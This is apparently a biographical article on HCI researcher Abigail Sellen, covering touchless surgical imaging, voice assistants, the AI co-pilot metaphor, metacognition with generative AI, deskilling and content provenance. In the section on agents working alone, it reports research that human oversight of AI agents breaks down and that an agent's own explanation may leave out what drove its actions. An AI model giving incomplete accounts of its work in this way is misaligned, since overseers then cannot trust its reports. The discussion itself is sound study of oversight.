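The surgeon Tom Carrell used the system on 8 May 2012 to repair an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the aorta. In *Kinect imaging lets surgeons keep their focus*, Carrell reports having had "very intuitive control", after years of calling instructions across the room. That is encouraging, but Carrell was hardly an independent judge, since he co-wrote *Interactional Order and Constructed Ways of Seeing with Touchless Imaging Systems* with O'Hara, Gonzalez and colleagues. Finding out whether touchless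 control makes surgery quicker or safer would require comparing operations with and without it. The hospital's "first" is also narrow, because other researchers had been using hand gestures to control medical images since the mid-2000s, and Sunnybrook Hospital in Toronto had a simpler Kinect system for paging through scans.

### What people expected of voice assistants

Surgeons could learn a short list of spoken commands, but Apple's Siri and its competitors seemed to offer much more, and their users had no such list. For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana, including two people who used both Siri and Google Now.

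People mainly wanted an assistant for times when their hands were busy, such as while cycling, driving or looking after children. Many of its failures took that benefit away, for example when it responded with a page of search results and they had to stop and look at the screen. They learned to speak slowly and in keywords, and mostly kept to simple jobs such as checking the weather or setting a reminder. One man asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, and Siri offered to search the Web for "what about tomorrow". Most people gave up on a task after two to six failures. Many would not let the assistant make a phone call, in case it rang somebody they had not spoken to for years.

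All but one of the users had started by playing with the assistant, for instance asking it for jokes. This helped them find out what it could do, but a witty reply also suggested more intelligence than the system had. People with less technical knowledge began with higher expectations and tended to blame themselves when it failed. Those who knew that speech recognition was difficult were more patient and tried other wordings. Google Now had less of a personality, and its users had a more accurate idea of what it could do.

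Luger and Sellen explain the results with two of Norman's terms. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants to do and the actions a system makes available. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what state the system is in and what it has done. Half the users said that they did not know what their assistant could do, and most could not tell whether it was learning from them. Luger and Sellen wanted designers to make an assistant's abilities and limits clear before it failed, and to reconsider what its jokes led people to expect.

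The sample was small. It consisted of self-described regular users, so it probably missed many people who had tried an assistant and given up. The paper is also inconsistent about gender. It reports that four of the five women found that their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, and that this was less of a problem for the men, but later reports no meaningful differences between men and women.

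Today's assistants run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. They can follow a conversation, understand loosely worded requests and carry out tasks with many steps, and they can easily answer the question about tomorrow's weather. These abilities have narrowed the gulf of execution much more than the gulf of evaluation. Siri's users found its limits within a few attempts because its failures were obvious, but a current assistant can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the user may have no sign of the error.

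### Deputy director, and the case for intelligible AI

By 2016 Sellen was managing the laboratory's Human Experience & Design group, according to the contributor notes to a paper by O'Hara, Sellen and Wachs. She was also the laboratory's deputy director by that December, when John Roach, a Microsoft Research writer, described her as such in an article about new ACM fellows.

In February 2017 ACM asked her which area of computing most needed a more human-centred approach. She chose AI because AI systems increasingly make decisions for people, using data and algorithms that those people cannot see. She argued that people find a system harder to use and stop trusting it if they do not understand it, so designers had to make systems "more intelligible" as well as more intelligent. She also wanted AI to augment human abilities rather than compete with them.

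In her own interviews, the people who knew least about voice assistants at first expected too much of them, and lost confidence only after failures. This suggests that helping people understand a system is as useful for preventing too much trust as it is for building trust, particularly when the system's mistakes are hard to spot.

Sellen described what this meant in practice in a talk at Lancaster University, which Goldsworthy heard and recounts in *Symbiotic Design*. Sellen's main example was Assess MS, a project with the drug company Novartis to measure the severity of multiple sclerosis from recordings of patients' movements. Neurologists were using a coarse and partly subjective scale. They also ran the standard tests in different orders, which could change how a patient moved. A neurologist can allow for that, but it causes problems for a machine-learning system.

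The team put the neurologist's screen on the back of the recording unit, which encouraged neurologists to stand behind it instead of blocking the camera. They also tried heatmaps and other ways of presenting the data, but neurologists still found the original videos most useful. Sellen said that users need to understand what a system can sense, what patterns it finds, how it labels them and what rules it follows when it acts. According to Goldsworthy, Sellen added that a system need not always be right as long as users can understand why it was wrong. That is reasonable for an app that suggests labels for photographs, another of her examples, but it is not enough in medicine, because a doctor has to notice the error before an explanation can help.

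### Honours and honorary professorships

Most of Sellen's major honours came during these years. The first came in 2011, when she was elected to the CHI Academy, through which ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction honours people who have shaped the field. She was a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering by February 2017, when ACM mentioned it. ACM also named her a fellow for 2016, its highest grade of membership, "for contributions to human-computer interaction and the design of human-centered technology".

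In February 2020, the US National Academy of Engineering elected her as an international member for "contributions that ensure consideration of human capabilities in the design of computer systems", according to Microsoft's *News & features*. That description would fit her work on mode errors just as well as her work at Microsoft.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected her a Fellow in May 2021, while she was still deputy director. The announcement describes her as one of the most highly cited and influential scientists in HCI. The University of Toronto also highlights her work on video conferencing, which it says had recently gained "pivotal significance". By then, nearly thirty years after the Hydra experiments, the pandemic had moved a large share of the world's meetings onto video.

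In 2016 and 2017, Sellen held honorary professorships at University College London and the University of Nottingham. Her current Microsoft Research profile lists University College London and Lancaster University, but not Nottingham.

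## Laboratory director, vice president and research on AI, 2021 to 2026

Sellen became director of the Cambridge laboratory between 2022 and May 2024. Chris Bishop held the post until 2022, when he founded a new team on AI for science, according to his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Christopher Bishop*. Sellen was director by 23 May 2024, when Microsoft released the podcast by Huizinga and Sellen.

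The date she left the post is also uncertain. The laboratory's web page, Microsoft Research's *Transforming the world through deep research*, still carried her statement as director in July 2025. By January 2026, Microsoft Research's web page *Aditya Nori* listed Nori, who had led the laboratory's work on machine intelligence, as director. She probably handed over between those dates, though web pages can be slow to change. The Royal Society's page on her gives her present title, vice president and distinguished scientist, but includes a biography that still calls her deputy director.

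In May 2024 the laboratory she directed had four research areas, according to Microsoft Research: AI that serves people fairly across the world, hardware for data centres, machine learning for science and industry, and new ways of using computers. It worked closely with Microsoft's laboratory in Nairobi. Her own papers from these years are mostly about generative AI, which produces text, pictures or computer code on request.

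### *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*

Sellen and Horvitz (2023) asked in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* what designers of AI could learn from aviation. Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Microsoft was already selling AI products called Copilot, so neither of them was neutral about the metaphor. They like it because the pilot makes the critical decisions and takes responsibility for the flight, while the co-pilot helps monitor the situation and takes over tasks when needed.

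Much of their argument comes from "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something goes wrong. By then they are out of practice and may not know what the machine has been doing.

Monitoring is difficult. In a classic study, even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over is even harder if the person's attention has been elsewhere. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 had an engine failure while on autopilot. Reliance on the autopilot contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. Airlines try to prevent the loss of skills by giving pilots faults to diagnose in simulators.

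Pilots have also trusted the autopilot too much, either accepting whatever it did or failing to act until it alerted them. Researchers call this automation bias. Sellen and Horvitz compare it with deference between people. At Tenerife in 1977, the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their captain contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history.

Tenerife is an awkward example for Sellen and Horvitz, because they want a clear hierarchy with the human in charge, and hierarchy was part of the problem there. A good co-pilot has to be able to tell the captain that he is wrong. They allow for this by suggesting that for some tasks the AI should monitor the person, as a spell checker does.

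Sellen and Horvitz also advise involving people throughout a task, not only when something goes wrong. They say designers should make clear what a system can do and how confident it is in each answer, which develops Sellen's 2017 call for intelligible AI. Designers should also show new users examples of both right and wrong output. Sellen and Horvitz like the idea of AI as a coach, which leaves people with skills they keep after they switch it off.

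They concede that human oversight does not always improve the result, since machines can be more accurate at prediction and diagnosis. They would still keep the human in charge in those cases, for the sake of accountability. This is a weaker reason than safety, especially as they also complain that people are often blamed for badly designed systems. If the machine is usually right and the human cannot realistically check it, calling the human the pilot mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

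The version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2024 concedes that people may prefer to let AI work without detailed oversight when they understand its behaviour and goals and the stakes are low. It adds that people may judge differently depending on whether they see the AI's recommendation before or after forming their own view, and that they are unlikely to notice this effect.

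Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, had rejected the co-pilot metaphor years earlier, at an MIT event on software agents. Litt (2025) retells the argument in *enough ai copilots we need ai huds*. In his example, a co-pilot who sees another plane coming shouts "collision, go right and down!" Weiser instead wanted a cockpit that kept pilots so aware of their surroundings that they would no more hit another plane than walk into a wall. Sellen and Horvitz's spell checker is closer to Weiser's cockpit than to a co-pilot, because it underlines a word and the writer can deal with it or ignore it without a conversation.

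### Agents that work alone

AI agents now often work for hours at a time, planning their own steps and using other software. The person who starts one is not much like a captain, who shares a single job with another trained pilot when either could do it alone. An agent's user may be busy with something else, running several agents, or unable to do the task themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how human oversight of AI agents breaks down. Agents produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than people can read them. They also ask for permission so often that people start to approve requests without paying attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Reading the agent's own explanation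 is not a safe alternative, because it may leave out what drove the agent's actions.

So a designer who follows the advice to keep humans in the loop by adding permission requests can make the vigilance problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues prefer interfaces that slow people down at important moments and help them catch up with what the agent has done. They also want employers to rotate the people who do the checking, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills.

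The comparison with aviation is too gloomy in one respect, because a user can often stop an agent, undo its changes or have it work on a copy of the files, whereas nobody can pause a plane in mid-air. The dangerous actions are those where this is impossible, such as making a payment or publishing private data. It seems better for people to concentrate on those actions than to try to monitor everything. The 2024 version's exception for low-stakes work supports this. But the exception also requires that people understand the AI's behaviour, which is much harder with an agent that makes its own plans.

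Siân Lindley, Sellen's long-standing colleague, now leads work on this problem in Cambridge. Her Project Ensemble builds tools to help people and agents keep a shared understanding through long pieces of work, according to Microsoft Research's page *Siân Lindley*.

### Writing an email with AI

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023), which Sellen co-wrote with six others, uses metacognition to explain why people find generative AI difficult. Metacognition is psychologists' term for the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, which even a short task with a chatbot requires. Sellen and her colleagues compare the user to a manager, who has to know what they want, divide up the work, judge what comes back and decide what to delegate at all. The paper appeared in May 2024 at CHI, the main HCI conference.

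One of their examples is an email to a senior colleague. Someone writing it themselves would choose a suitable tone without thinking about it. To get the same email from an AI system, they may have to explain who will read it, what tone to take and what they want the reader to do, which requires them to be aware of goals they would normally leave unspoken. They may also have to break the task into steps, such as combining notes, cutting them to two paragraphs and then changing the tone.

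A writer asks an AI system for an email, and the draft sounds too stiff. The prompt may have been vague, the system may be bad at this kind of email, or it may be bad luck, because the same prompt can produce a different draft each time. The writer can reword the request, split it up or try again, but asking for a warmer tone may also change the part about the deadline. They have to judge how good they are at prompting and be willing to change their approach.

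In a study of people improving a chatbot, some participants avoided effective prompts even after the interviewer had shown them that the prompts worked. Tankelevitch and colleagues attribute this partly to inflexible thinking, but they also blame systems for giving people so little feedback.

Next the writer has to check the draft, which depends on how well they can assess their own judgement. Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish calibration, which is how closely a person's overall confidence matches their accuracy, from resolution, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the email contains ten factual statements, eight of them correct, and the writer is 80% sure of each. The writer is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so they don't know which two statements to look up. Resolution is more useful for checking an AI's work. Fluent writing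 makes checking harder, because people tend to think less about information that is easy to take in.

The writer also has to decide whether to use AI at all, since explaining what a three-line email should say may take longer than writing it.

Some evidence supports the emphasis on self-confidence. In a chess study, players' self-confidence predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. In a study of logical reasoning, poor performers overrated themselves and relied on the AI too little. These findings are a useful correction to the lessons from aviation, which are mostly about trusting machines too much. However, neither study used generative AI, and Tankelevitch and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent research on it was missing.

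Tankelevitch and colleagues ran no experiment, and their framework can explain almost any difficulty after the event. For example, giving up early can be put down to a lack of confidence, and persisting with a bad prompt to a lack of flexibility. A better test would be whether the framework leads to tools that help. The researchers suggest building in support for planning and self-evaluation, and making systems easier to understand and customise so that using them takes less metacognition.

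### AICE and machine intelligence

As director, Sellen also oversaw research for AI, Cognition, and the Economy (AICE), a Microsoft Research initiative on how generative AI affects thinking, work and the economy. Explaining its purpose to Huizinga and their listeners in 2024, she said people were making extreme predictions about AI in both directions, and she expected the truth to lie in the middle. She wanted researchers to start with what AI could do, study its effects on particular tasks and people, and then extrapolate to jobs and society.

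Sellen thinks researchers can steer AI as well as predict where it is going, and that working at Microsoft gives her a chance to steer it. That is plausible for Microsoft's own products, but she gave no example of an AICE finding that had changed one.

Sellen noted that most studies measured how fast or how well people worked with AI, and far fewer examined how it affected them. Many people work out what they think by writing or making something. If AI does the writing, they may understand the subject less well and get worse at spotting errors. She did not think this was inevitable, and she wanted designers to avoid automating too much, leave people with agency, and build systems that help them think more deeply.

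Sellen compared AI to the calculator. Schools still teach arithmetic because people need to know whether an answer is in the right range. Anyone who has learned to round numbers can see that 48 × 21 should be about 1,000, but there is no equally quick way to check an AI summary of a 200-page contract.

She prefers the term "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", which she thinks implies that there is only one kind of intelligence and that machines are imitating ours. She wants AI to be a partner that is useful because it differs from us, as an ox is useful for ploughing because it is stronger than we are. She worries that human-sounding systems can fool people, and thinks they should not talk as if they had an inner life unless the user has knowingly chosen that, for example as entertainment. She stated as fact that they have no inner life, though philosophers disagree about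 whether a machine could have one.

Her other metaphor for AI was Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who knows what Bertie Wooster needs and which decisions to leave to him. Jeeves is an odd choice for somebody concerned with human agency, since he usually gets his own way.

Sellen also admitted that for many years she had not believed in AI. In the 1980s she saw engineers trying to write down experts' knowledge as rules for a computer, and thought they were "on a road to nowhere". When she was young, she had accepted her stepfather's idea of modelling people as machines, but she came to reject it, especially after meeting her husband, the sociologist with whom she wrote *The Myth of the Paperless Office*. Although she had known some of the pioneers of neural networks since her doctorate, she did not see where deep learning was heading when it took off. She is now amazed by what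 AI can do and no longer calls herself a sceptic.

### Are people losing skills?

Later evidence supports some of Sellen's worry. Mitchell and colleagues collect findings of weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and over-reliance among people who use AI. They also cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower connectivity between parts of the brain. Lower connectivity is weak evidence of a lost skill, because people who hand over part of a task will think less while doing it. Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether they have lost a skill.

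Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did better than the control group during practice, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it. Students who practised with a version designed to give hints instead of answers scored about the same as the control group in the exam.

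By contrast, Kestin and colleagues found in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025) that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class. Both experiments fit Sellen's view that the effect depends on the design. But both involved students over short periods, so they do not show what happens to an experienced doctor or programmer who stops practising for years. Mitchell and colleagues do not settle that either, because they argue for a position and mostly gather evidence of harm.

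Some skills are also not worth keeping, such as programming in hexadecimal, which few people miss, including Sellen. Losing a skill matters most where people still have to check the AI's work. *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) cites a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by Glean, a company that sells AI for the workplace. The survey estimated that they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week, or 16% of a 40-hour week, giving AI systems context, checking their output and correcting errors. The figure does not measure how much time the AI saved or how many errors people missed.

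### Provenance, generated interfaces and the Royal Society

Sellen's main focus at Microsoft is now provenance, the origin and editing history of digital content. Microsoft Research describes her team as studying how to make this information accessible, meaningful and useful to ordinary people. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record to a picture, showing where it came from and how it was edited. People can easily misread such a record. It may prove that a photograph came from a particular newspaper but not that the caption is true, and a picture with no record may be genuine.

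The team includes Horvitz and Viktor Kewenig, a co-author of the metacognition paper. Microsoft Research's *Project Provenance* also lists two research fellows for 2026. Dilrukshi Gamage, of the University of Colombo, is working on tools that help people understand media altered by AI. Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski, a doctoral student at MIT, is working on labels for different degrees of AI involvement. A single label saying "made with AI" would not distinguish between using AI to remove a speck of dust from a photograph, to remove a person from it or to invent the whole scene.

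In April 2026, Sellen, Lindley and six others published a workshop paper, "What does Generative UI mean for HCI Practice?", according to Microsoft Research. A generative user interface is one that AI produces on demand, including its buttons, forms and layout. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) usually test a design by watching many people use the same version, so if everyone gets a different screen, it is hard to know what a test result applies to. People also remember where they have seen things, as Sellen and O'Hara found with readers in the 1990s, and a constantly changing layout would make that memory useless.

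Sellen also contributed to Microsoft's *New Future of Work Report 2025*, published in December 2025. It has 54 authors, so it is weak evidence of her own views.

Outside Microsoft, she has served on several Royal Society committees and groups. She sat on its Human Transformation committee from November 2019 to November 2025, and on its sectional committee for computer sciences from November 2021 to October 2024. From July 2023 to May 2024 she served on the group for *Science in the age of AI*, the society's 2024 report on how AI is changing scientific research. In its booklet on women in innovation, the society reports her view that we now have to consider how we live with AI systems as well as how we interact with them. In July 2026 she was a member of a working group on science and the economy, part of the society's Science 2040 project.
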